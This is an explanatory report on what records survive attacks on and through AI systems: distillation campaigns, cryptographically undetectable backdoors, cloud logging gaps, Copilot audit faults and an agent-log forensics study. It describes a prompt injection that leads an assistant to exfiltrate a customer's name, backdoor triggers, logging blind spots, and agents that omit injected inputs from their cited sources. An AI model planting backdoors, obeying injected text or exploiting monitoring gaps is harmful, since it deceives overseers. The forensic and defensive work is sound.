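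Four requests in two days is fewer than many people send in a morning, but OpenAI found these because they shared a recognisable pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company then traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it shut down by 28 July. The operators wanted the models' reasoning text, which OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that they never cracked its encryption, broke into a database or reached users' saved conversations directly. An investigator who looked only for signs of a conventional break-in would probably have found none.

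In Anthropic's February cases, much of the evidence came from facts about the requests and accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic linked other accounts to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which Anthropic could not have seen from any single request.

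The September case against Moonshot is the hardest of these for a detector that reads prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude. Many of those prompts would then have been ordinary questions from real people. A provider that kept only the text might have had almost no evidence of an attack, but payment details, network addresses and timestamps could still have connected the accounts.

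Even those records cover only one provider's share of the requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports a warning from three US agencies that the companies involved spread requests over developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The model's developer sees only a reseller's account, though the reseller may know who the customer is. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. It says other companies confirmed some of its attributions by observing the same actors on their own platforms.

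Ordinary customers can resemble extractors too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly harmless data processing, in which a developer uses a model to clean and refine existing material. A company that sends the same type of request all day for this would fail the 30-in-1,000 test above because its queries are not independent.

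How much such mistakes matter depends on how common extraction is. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's newer classifier. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier would wrongly flag up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones, as in the intrusion example. But extraction may be far more common than 1 case in 100,000. If 1 request in 100 were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught 90% of them, a million requests would produce about 9,000 true alerts and at most 990 false ones. Those alerts would be worth acting on, whereas at 1 case in 100,000 false alerts could far outnumber true ones.

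Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. But a provider can count only the harvesting it recognises. If some extractors learned to look like ordinary customers, the provider would stop counting their traffic, and the measured reduction would be larger than the real one.

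OpenAI now looks for extraction both in single requests and in coordinated campaigns. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. OpenAI also tries to make each request less useful to an extractor. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The test measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many campaigns OpenAI finds in its logs.

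Outsiders can check very little of this because the records that would settle the matter are on the accusers' own servers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had already denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The accusers may be right, but they also have interests of their own, since the accused companies are competitors and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports.

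### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model and activated only by a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the strongest theoretical results on backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested.

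A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. This differs from the total variation limit, which applies even to someone with unlimited computing power. For example, such a person could work out which of two encrypted messages means "yes" and which means "no", but nobody can do so in a reasonable time without the key. A backdoored model may likewise differ from a clean one in a way that no practical test can find.

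Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results:

- **When the bank can only query the model.** The trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models disagree. Someone who has seen triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.
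- **When the bank can inspect everything.** For two simpler types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also rely on. Both types of model start from a layer of random numbers, and the trainer tampers only with those numbers.

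The second result is a serious problem for catching a dishonest trainer through better records. Because the trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, a complete log of the training, including the random numbers, would still look right to any efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest changing who controls the randomness. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together, and the trainer would then have to prove that it used them. They caution that such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and that it does not solve the harder case in which the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

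These results cover only classifiers, and the stronger guarantee applies to just two training methods, neither of which produces a modern language model. They show only that a trainer can build some undetectable backdoors, so a backdoor planted by other means may still be easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because statistical methods can often find the poisoned examples.

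The proofs also do not cover a log of the model in use. If the bank records every application and decision, the log will contain the triggered application, with its altered digits and the approval that followed, but someone still has to recognise it. An analyst might notice that applicants who used one broker kept getting loans they could not repay, or that a refused applicant succeeded after changing the amount by a few pence. Such a reversal would not prove there was a backdoor, because honestly trained classifiers also reverse some decisions after tiny changes to the input. If the bank rounds amounts to the nearest hundred before saving them, the log will not contain the trigger.

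A bank that suspects a backdoor can try to disable it without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each application before the model processes it, which may destroy the trigger. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the trigger is, and a trainer who expects the noise can design a trigger that survives it. Further training is less promising because Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can persist through it.

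### Models run from downloaded weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer then has no record of how the copies are used. Its log is empty whether someone uses a copy to write poetry or to plan a break-in, so the total variation distance is 0 and the empty log is not evidence either way. Any records are with whoever runs the copy, perhaps as files on a user's own machine or in the logs of a company that hosts the model for others. Someone who downloads weights from an untrusted source can inspect them, but Goldwasser and colleagues' second result shows that, for some types of model, inspection may not reveal a backdoor.

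A local copy also lets an attacker practise unobserved. Juuti and colleagues gave this as a reason to worry about model extraction, because a thief can use the stolen copy to find inputs that fool it, and some of those inputs will also fool the original. The failed attempts happen on the attacker's machine, so the original's operator may see only the input that works. Radware's early attempts on Deep Research, by contrast, ran on OpenAI's servers and failed against its safeguards, so OpenAI could have recorded them. An input that works on a copy may still fail on the original, because the two models can respond differently and a commercial product usually surrounds its model with filters that the copy lacks.

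A developer can extract abilities from other companies' models and then publish the model it builds with them. Anthropic claims that the Chinese company Zhipu used abilities extracted from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. If so, the American providers may have records of the queries that helped to build it, but they have no records of how people use the finished model. Zhipu has none either when people run it on their own machines. If someone uses such a copy to attack a company, the first record outside the attacker's control may be in the victim's logs.

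## What commercial AI services record, on paper and under test

When a company rents a model from a cloud provider, the provider could also keep records of an attack, whereas someone who runs downloaded weights has only their own records. The contents of the provider's records depend largely on settings that someone chose, or never looked at, before the attack. Providers document these settings in detail, but two security companies tested whether Microsoft's products write the log entries that Microsoft promises, and both found entries missing.

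### What the customer's own log contains

Companies that build their own AI assistants can rent models through Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI (part of Microsoft's Foundry platform) or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. None of the three saves a log of model requests until the customer sets it up. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* and Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* both describe this logging as off by default. Azure generates request logs automatically but, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, does not store them until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" that specifies where to send them.

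Microsoft 365 Copilot is a finished product, and its audit entries normally appear without the customer building anything. The table shows what a customer could find in each case.

| Service | Does the customer's log hold prompts and outputs by default? | What the customer can see with logging on | Where tool calls appear | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | No | Full requests and responses, time, model, caller's identity, token counts | In the text of responses and later requests | September 2026 |
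| Azure OpenAI, native log | No | Time, operation, model and message lengths; caller's identity with some sign-in methods | Nowhere | May 2026; sample entry from October 2024 |
| Azure OpenAI behind a gateway | No | Up to 8,192 bytes of each request, and response text | In the text, if it fits | October 2024 |
| Google's platform | No | Full requests and responses, time, model | In the text of responses and later requests | Autumn 2026 |
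| Microsoft 365 Copilot, audit log | No | User, time, and the files that Copilot read | As references to those files | August 2025 |

The entries on tool calls for Bedrock and Google are inferred from how agents work. The model outputs a tool call, and the application passes the result back in the next input, so a log with the full text of inputs and outputs should contain both the call and its result. Any record that the tool ran would be in the application's logs or the company's network logs.

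Azure's native log is the most limited of these. Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, a guide from a maker of log-search software, notes that the default logging leaves out inputs and outputs, and that customers who want them logged have to route requests through a separate Azure gateway. In *Artificial authentication*, Graeber compares the two logs for a test message, "Hello!", sent in October 2024. The native log recorded the request's length, 72 bytes, which would be the same for any other six-character message, while the gateway's log recorded the message itself. The two entries share a request number, so an investigator with both can match them.

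Graeber, who writes for the security company Red Canary, also found that the native log records the caller's identity when an application signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, but leaves that field empty when the application uses an API key (a password for software). Attackers often prefer to steal these keys because a key works until someone replaces it.

Sources disagree about whether the native log contains prompts and responses. *How do I see the logs of my model calls*, a July 2025 answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, says it does and gives a search for the two fields that should hold them. Graeber's sample entry has neither field, and Elastic's guide agrees with Graeber. Their account is more convincing because it rests on an actual entry, though Microsoft could have changed the log since 2024. A customer can check its own system in a few minutes by sending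 a harmless message and searching the log for it.

Azure customers can also store prompts and responses by connecting Foundry to Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, according to a notice that Microsoft updated in March 2026. Administrators have to opt in, and worldwide rollout was due to begin in May 2026.

Customers control where these logs go and largely how long they last. AWS delivers Bedrock's logs to storage in the customer's own account, and Google writes its logs to a database table the customer chooses. In an investigation, the customer can therefore search the text without asking anyone else for it. But if the customer never turned on logging or has since deleted the logs, nobody else is likely to have a copy of the text.

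### Gaps that remain after logging is on

A customer can turn on logging and still have no record of the relevant request. Bedrock logs calls made through only one of its endpoints, the network addresses that software uses to reach it. AWS warns that Bedrock does not currently log the same kinds of call made through another endpoint. An investigator with an empty Bedrock log would therefore need to know which endpoint the application used, and this may be recorded only in the application's source code.

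Size limits can also leave gaps in the logs. Bedrock includes up to 100 KB of each request and response in the log entry and puts anything larger in separate storage, if the customer has set that up. Google Cloud records neither the request nor the response if together they exceed 10 MB, so an agent that read large attachments could leave no entry for that step. The Azure gateway's 8,192-byte limit is roughly 1,300 words of English. An agent's standing instructions and a few emails could easily fill that space before the hostile message was logged.

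Google also lets customers save on storage by logging only a sample of requests. At a rate of 10%, a request that contains an injected email has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the log. The chance of logging the email may be higher for a longer task, because many agents resend the whole conversation with every request. If the email were in all five requests of a task and Google sampled each one independently, the chance of at least one copy in the log would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a log without the email would still be weak evidence that no attack happened.

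Metadata may be missing too. *Vertex AI Audit Logging with Terraform*, a post on a developers' blog, reports that by default Google's platform does not log who called which model and when. In *How to enable request/response logging for Vertex AI finetuned Gemini models?*, a user of Google's forum says they turned on logging for a customised model but never found the request and response text in the logs. This is one unconfirmed complaint, and the user may have misconfigured the logging, but a company in the same position would have believed it was keeping a full record.

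### One injected instruction under two configurations

Suppose the company in the supplier example had built its own assistant. The assistant sends the model the employee's question along with the emails, one of which contains an instruction to open an attacker's page and include a customer's name in the address. The assistant itself then opens the page from the company's network and sends what came back to the model in a second request.

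The table compares two versions of this assistant. One uses Azure OpenAI with the native log and an API key, and the other uses Bedrock with text logging on.

| Event | Azure OpenAI, native log and API key | Amazon Bedrock, text logging on |
|---|---|---|
| The application sends the question and emails | Time, model, length; no caller identity | Full text, including the injected instruction, and the caller's identity |
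| The model asks to open the attacker's page | Length of the response | The tool's name and the full address, including the customer's name |
| The application opens the page | Nothing | Nothing |
| The application sends the page to the model | Time, model, length | Full text of the page |
| The model answers the employee | Length of the response | Full text |

In the Azure version, the investigator would see two successful requests, the same as after any question that involved a web page. The request lengths would hardly help, since one long email changes the size of a request far more than a stolen name does. The theft would be easier to find in the company's network log, which might show an unfamiliar domain.

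The Bedrock version contains nearly everything an analyst needs. The analyst could search for the attacker's domain, find it in the model's output, and then find the email containing the same domain in the input just before. This would show that the instruction was in the model's input when it made the call, which is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the email caused the call. The analyst would still want the network log to confirm that the request left the company's network.

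These differences depend more on configuration than on the choice of provider. With a gateway, the Azure log would include the injected instruction too, if it came early enough in the request. If the customer had never turned on Bedrock's logging, there would be no invocation log to search. An Azure customer who had not set up any logging would have only automatic metrics, which Microsoft describes as counts of things like requests and tokens.

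### What the provider keeps for itself

Providers also keep some prompts and outputs to check whether customers are misusing their models, a practice they call abuse monitoring. These records are separate from the customer's log, and a zero data retention arrangement can remove them.

| Service | What the provider may keep | For how long | Effect of zero data retention or a similar exemption | Date of the terms |
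|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer interface | Abuse-monitoring logs of all use, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | OpenAI leaves an approved customer's content out of these logs | Undated |
| Azure OpenAI | Samples of prompts and outputs, if monitoring detects possible abuse | No period given | Microsoft stops storing them for approved customers but may still check them automatically | May 2026 |
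| Google's ordinary models | Prompts, if a classifier finds suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default | Autumn 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google's platform | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days | Google treats this log as compatible with zero data retention for customers with a master agreement | Autumn 2026 |
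| "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Google's platform | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Only with the model provider's approval, and not always possible | Autumn 2026 |
| Google's Deep Research agent | Prompts, search results and other session data | Seven days | The customer cannot turn this off | Autumn 2026 |

Google and Microsoft keep flagged samples to catch customers who break the rules, so the samples may be of little use to a customer who has been attacked. Neither company keeps anything unless a classifier finds something suspicious, and the classifier might miss an injected email that reads like ordinary business correspondence. For ordinary Google models, Google Cloud mentions keeping only the prompts, so even a flagged attack might leave no copy of what the model did in response.

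Logs of all use, such as those OpenAI describes, are much more likely to include an attack that nobody noticed. But they belong to the provider and last about a month. The only access Microsoft describes to its stored samples is by its own authorised employees, who retrieve them by request number after a manager approves. A victim would have to persuade the provider to search before the records expired.

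The retention period can be uncertain. Google Cloud's documentation gives a maximum of 30 days for the "Advanced AI" models, but the contract that covers them, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, allowed up to 60 days in a version from June 2026. The contract may permit longer retention than Google practices, or Google may have updated one document but not yet the other. An investigator should plan on 30 days but ask Google whether it keeps the data for up to 60.

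"Zero data retention" also means different things to different providers. OpenAI uses the term for what OpenAI itself keeps. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers who want zero retention to leave their own request logging off too, because that log is also stored with Google. A customer who followed this advice would have neither the provider's copy nor its own request log, only whatever its application recorded.

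Google still stores prompts and responses sent through its Interactions API, an interface for conversations of several turns, unless the developer explicitly tells it not to. When a model on the platform uses Google Search to support its answers, Google Cloud keeps the search queries and some context for up to three days, and customers can't turn this off. Google does not link that data to any customer, so it would probably be useless for investigating an attack on one.

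For Gemini 4 Argon, Google may keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days and still consider this consistent with zero retention, because the log is inside the customer's environment and Google's staff do not review it. An investigator who heard that a company had zero retention might not look for this log. It is unclear from Google's description whether the customer's own staff could read it.

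Azure customers can check whether Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. According to Microsoft, the "ContentLogging" property appears with the value "false" if it has, and does not appear otherwise. An investigator can use this to decide whether to ask Microsoft for a copy of any stored data, although the setting may have been different on the day of the attack. Features that store conversation history, such as the Responses API, keep their data in the customer's Azure account, where the customer can delete it at any time.

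A company that buys a model through a reseller may not know whom to ask for records, and it would be better to find out before an attack. On Google's platform, customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic, so both companies may hold the text. In April 2026, a customer using Claude through Microsoft asked on Microsoft's support site what Anthropic retained, if anything, and whose terms governed it (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*). Meyer read the documentation as saying that Anthropic runs Claude on its own infrastructure while Microsoft handles identity and billing.

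### Missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot

All of this describes what the services should record. To find out what they actually record, a tester has to perform a known action and look for its entry in the log. We call this a seeded test because the tester plants the event.

On 4 July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a company that sells security training and software for spotting risky behaviour by employees, noticed that Microsoft's Copilot sometimes read a file and returned information from it without the audit log showing this. He was trying to generate audit entries for a feature Pistachio was developing that relied on them. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, which Pistachio published that August, reports that whether the entry appeared depended on how Copilot presented its answer. Microsoft has not explained why presenting an answer differently affected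 the record of how Copilot had obtained it.

Copilot's access to a file normally creates a different log entry from a user opening the file directly, so an investigator who searched only for opened files would miss Copilot's access even when the log was working. When the fault occurred, neither entry appeared.

This matters most when an employee is the suspect. Pistachio gives the example of someone who collects a company's files before leaving to start a competitor. The company might use the audit log to show which files the person had read, but Copilot could have read any of them without creating an entry. A hospital that had to prove who saw a patient's record would have the same problem.

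Pistachio reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and by 10 July the researcher found that Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. An investigator should treat the log as unreliable until 17 August, because Pistachio's account does not show how much the earlier change fixed.

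The fault was also older than Pistachio first thought. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it about a year before. If it persisted throughout, it was present from January 2025, when Aim discovered EchoLeak, until Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May. A company checking its Copilot log for signs of EchoLeak could not have been certain that the log listed every file Copilot had read.

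Microsoft rated the fault "important" but did not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a software flaw. According to Pistachio, Microsoft first said that CVEs are for flaws that require customers to act, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Pistachio objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft replied that it would not issue a CVE because the fault was not "critical". Pistachio accepts that the second reason fits the policy but disagrees with the policy itself. The first reason seems inconsistent with the handling of EchoLeak, which received a CVE even though customers had nothing to install.

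In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. Without Pistachio's post, most of them would have had no reason to doubt their logs from this period. Not telling them seems a more serious failure than the fault itself, because a company that knows about a gap can allow for it and perhaps look for other evidence.

Pistachio tells companies with Copilot licences that their audit log is "probably wrong", but its evidence does not quite support this. It shows one request that produced a log entry and one that did not, but does not report how many trials were run or estimate how often ordinary use would trigger the fault. The researcher says he first saw the fault by chance, but could not provide a screenshot because Copilot had cut the conversation from its history. Microsoft fixed the fault, so it was real, but it might have affected one file access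 in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Missing administrative events in Copilot Studio

Microsoft says it logs administrative activity in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents, by default for every customer, and it publishes a list of the logged events. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells log-monitoring software, were studying a different attack on Copilot Studio when they noticed that some changes to an agent's settings produced no log entries.

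Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test in which researchers created an agent and changed its authentication (the rules for who may use it) and the settings of App Insights, a monitoring service that can record the agent's conversations. They also shared and published the agent. After 30 minutes, the audit log contained only events for the agent's creation and for calls to the underlying service. The other actions were still missing from the log after 24 hours.

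The two events that did appear strengthen the test because they show that the audit log was on, that entries from Copilot Studio could reach it and that the researchers were searching in the right place.

| Documented event | August 2025 | October 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an agent's authentication | Missing | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Change to an agent's App Insights logging | Missing | Logged | Inconsistent |
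| Sharing an agent | Missing | Logged | No new gap reported |
| Publishing an agent | Missing | Logged | No new gap reported |

Two of the missing events are particularly important for investigators. If someone removes an agent's authentication, strangers can use it and perhaps obtain the data it can reach. If someone also turns off its App Insights logging, there may be no record of what those strangers asked. The audit entries for the two changes should show who made them. Copilot's usual entry for a conversation would also be missing, because Copilot writes it only for users who have signed in, according to Datadog Security Labs.

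The logs still recorded sign-ins to Copilot Studio, the creation and deletion of agents, and general calls to the service, and Datadog recommends searching these records for the affected period. They could show that an employee's account was active in Copilot Studio on a particular afternoon, but an investigator would have to interview the employee or inspect the agent's current settings to learn what had changed.

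Microsoft was more forthcoming with Datadog than it had been with Pistachio. Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft confirmed on 15 September that it could reproduce them, rated them "important" on 23 September and had fixed them by 5 October. When Datadog repeated its test that month, all four events appeared.

Datadog had also asked about a fifth event that was still missing. On 4 November, Microsoft replied that this event was "logging as intended" and changed the documentation to match. The old documentation may well have been wrong, but a customer who relied on it would have expected an entry that Copilot Studio did not write.

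On 13 November Datadog reported that the authentication and App Insights events had stopped appearing. Microsoft asked for more test data, and in December it said it was developing another fix, due by 15 January 2026. On 16 January Datadog found that one of the two events sometimes appeared. On 2 March Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog still considered the problem unresolved when it published on 10 March.

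Outsiders can't tell which company was right about the later gaps. Microsoft might have tested on a system with different settings or a newer version, or Datadog's log entries might have arrived after it stopped looking. Datadog's post recommends that customers search for the same two events to find suspicious changes. Given its own results, finding no match would be only weak evidence that no such changes occurred, though a match would still be informative.

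### How much a seeded test can prove

A single missing entry proves a gap if the tester performed the action, searched the log correctly and waited long enough. Microsoft reproduced Datadog's original four gaps, which removes most doubt about whether those conditions were met. Microsoft also fixed the Copilot fault that Pistachio reported, which it would have been unlikely to do if the log had been complete.

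Proving that a log is complete is much harder. Suppose a tester performs the same action n times and finds an entry every time. If the log drops entries at random at rate r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missing entries.

| Actions performed, all logged | Highest rate of missing entries still plausible |
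|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single successful test is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If a service dropped half its log entries, one retest would succeed half the time, but five in a row would succeed only about 3% of the time. Datadog's post does not give the number of repetitions behind its October result, so the two events may have been logged unreliably even then.

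The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real events. Whether Copilot's log recorded a request depended on how Copilot presented the answer, so a tester who made 300 requests with the usual kind of answer could have found 300 entries and concluded that the log was nearly perfect. That conclusion would have been correct only for that kind of answer. No tester can try every way of using an assistant that accepts any sentence as a command.

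Test results also go out of date. Customers don't choose when Microsoft updates Copilot, and Datadog's two events went from missing to logged to unreliable within three months. An investigator would want a test run close to the date of the attack, on the same product and with the same settings. A company could get one by running a few harmless test actions every week and raising an alarm when an expected log entry doesn't appear.

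Both testers had a commercial interest in their findings. Datadog uses its post to direct readers to its paid detection rules for Copilot Studio, and Pistachio ends its post with an invitation to book a demonstration. Microsoft's replies are known mainly through the testers' accounts. There is good reason, then, to be careful with claims about how many customers the gaps affected, but less reason to doubt that the gaps existed, because Microsoft rated both reports "important" and changed its products in response.

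The two cases do not show that Microsoft's logs are worse than its competitors'. Both companies found the faults while working on something else, which happened to involve Microsoft's products. A customer of Amazon or Google who wants the same assurance would have to plant some events and look for them in the logs.

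## Laboratory studies of reconstructing events from what was saved

A seeded test shows whether a known action produces a log entry. Investigators have the harder job of inferring events they did not see from the log entries. To test how well this works, researchers have run AI systems themselves, so that they knew what had happened, and then checked how much of it could be reconstructed from the saved records.

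### Models run on the user's own computer

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined what three popular programs for running downloaded models leave behind on the user's machine. LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window. Ollama runs a model in the background and takes requests from a command line or from other programs. The third program, llama.cpp, is the engine that both of them use, and people can also run it directly from a command line.

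Murtuza installed each program on clean Windows and Linux virtual machines, copied the disks before and after use, and captured the machines' memory during chats. For each of the six combinations of program and operating system, Murtuza then entered ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk for the conversation.

| Program | What the ten-prompt test recovered from disk | Other records on disk |
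|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All prompts and answers, with times and the model's name | Monthly server logs, attached files, text extracted from documents, requests sent by other programs |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at its command line, but no answers | A server log of start-ups, model loading and requests; a list of downloaded models |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program, but none typed in an interactive session | Model files |

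The programs keep different records because people use them differently. LM Studio saves each conversation in a separate file. Ollama's history file records only prompts typed at its command line. Prompts sent from another program may still appear in the server log if the user has turned on detailed logging. An empty Ollama history is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the model. llama.cpp keeps no history, and Murtuza recovered its prompts from the operating system's list of recent commands.

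The computer's memory may be the only source of the prompt and answer from an interactive llama.cpp session. Both are there while the program runs, but they disappear when it closes or the machine shuts down. Murtuza gives no recovery rate for memory, so the study does not show how often an investigator who arrived in time would recover them.

LM Studio's extra files could preserve evidence of an attack. If a user asked a model about a document that contained injected instructions, the extracted text might still be on the disk after the user deleted the document. Even a fully recoveredconversation can differ from what the model received, because LM Studio formats each prompt before passing it on. The formatted version appears only in a live stream, which LM Studio does not save unless the user redirects it to a file.

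The test used only ten prompts on each of two operating systems. By the calculation used for seeded tests, 20 successes out of 20 still leave a loss rate of up to 14% plausible, and prompts from the same scripted session are hardly independent. The test also covered only the main prompt histories. Murtuza describes the other files without measuring how reliably the programs write them, and the paper is inconsistent about LM Studio's server logs. Its text says LM Studio saves them every month, while its summary table lists only the live stream. It would be wise for an investigator to install the same version and check what it saves.

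Murtuza only partly investigated containers, which package a program separately from the rest of the machine, and left for future work the traces of fine-tuning (further training of a model) and of retrieval systems that search large outside collections. Murtuza also did not test third-party web interfaces or servers shared by several users. A company that built an assistant on a local model would probably use several of these, so the results apply better to one person's laptop than to a company's system. The prompts were harmless questions and requests for code, and the study included no attack on a model.

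### Tracing a bank transfer through a saved run

An agent's run is harder to reconstruct than a chat because the investigator also needs to know which input led to which action. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* tests whether saved records can establish one part of this, namely which document an agent cited for a value it used.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank, in which agents carry out tasks such as paying a bill. In some runs, an attacker could add text to a document or a transaction description that the agent would read. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". The researchers took 96 saved runs, half of them from the group assigned an injected instruction. In 64 of the 96, they used a fixed rule to identify an action that used a traceable value, such as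 an account number.

The audit asks three questions about each value:

1. Does it appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

Text search can answer the first two if the records are available. The third needs the identifier binding as well. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels that the agent cited, and m the saved table that links each label to a record. The answer to the third question is then

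J = H ∩ m(B)

which means the records that both contain the value and appear among those the agent cited. If H and B each have at least one member but m is missing, nobody can calculate J.

In one case, the agent opened a bill containing the recipient's account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3" for the transfer. An investigator with the tool log can see that the number was in the bill before the agent used it, which answers the second question. But nothing in the log ties "in-3" to the bill. The researchers gave this case to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the table linking "in-3" to the bill. Sonnet answered both times that "in-3" was the bill.

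The study uses four outcomes to describe such answers, and the table applies them to this one.

| Outcome | Meaning | "The bill", without the link | "The bill", with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the complete reference | The answer matches the full record, which only the researchers have | Yes | Yes |
| Supported finding | The answer is definite, and the supplied records justify it | No | Yes |
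| Justified abstention | The reader declines to answer because the supplied records cannot settle the question | No | No |
| Unsupported assertion | The reader claims more than the supplied records can establish | Yes | No |

Without the link, Sonnet's answer was correct but unsupported. Sonnet should have said that the records were not enough to answer the question.

Suppose an attacker had put the same account number in a transaction description that the agent also read. H would then have two members, and "in-3" could refer to either the genuine bill or the attacker's text. An investigator who assumed it was the bill could mistake a theft for an ordinary payment, and a colleague could not correct the mistake without the saved link.

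The researchers tested two readers, Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In 28 of the 64 cases, the third question could not be answered without the link.

| Reader and records | Supported findings | Justified abstentions | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, without links | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with links | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, without links | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
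| Luna, with links | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the links, 85% of Sonnet's unsupported assertions were correct, compared with 57% of Luna's, but someone who had only the same records could not have told which were correct. Sonnet could read the logs, since it found every earlier location of the value in all 64 cases, but it mistakenly answered a question that the records did not have enough information to answer.

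Across all 64 cases, the links raised the number of Sonnet's answers that the supplied records justified from 26 to 49. Sonnet's agreement with the complete reference rose only from 46 to 49, so a test that scored accuracy alone would have missed most of this improvement.

Asking another model would not have solved the problem, because without the links Sonnet and Luna gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. For this narrow task, a simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels was clearly the better tool. It made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the links, because it declined to answer whenever the link was missing. Even with every link, both models got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong.

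Accurate saved links can also mislead, because they show only the sources the agent chose to cite. In a separate set of runs, four attacks succeeded. Each time, the agent's list of sources for its first harmful action omitted the input containing the injected text, although two of the agents had cited that input earlier. An investigator who followed only that action's citations would have missed the injected text.

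A citation does not prove what caused an action. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, recommends tracing each significant action back through the session transcript and classifying it as something the user directly instructed, the agent's reading of an ambiguous instruction, the agent's own initiative, or indeterminate. The study also warns that a model can respond differently to the same inputs, so even a complete set of inputs may not yield a single explanation.

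The evidence-binding results come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the links themselves, so the results do not show how often real systems fail to save them. It can also be hard to decide whether an attack succeeded. Under the researchers' fixed rules for what the agent was authorised to do, 23 of the 694 runs in the wider set counted as incidents, 394 did not, and 277 (about 40%) stayed unresolved.

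### Language models as log investigators

Security teams increasingly want language models to read their logs, and Hugging Face used AI to analyse its own logs after the July 2026 intrusion. Two studies tested models on logs from known attacks. Both used models released before 2026, so current ones would probably score higher. The logs came from operating systems and networks and included no execution traces from AI agents.

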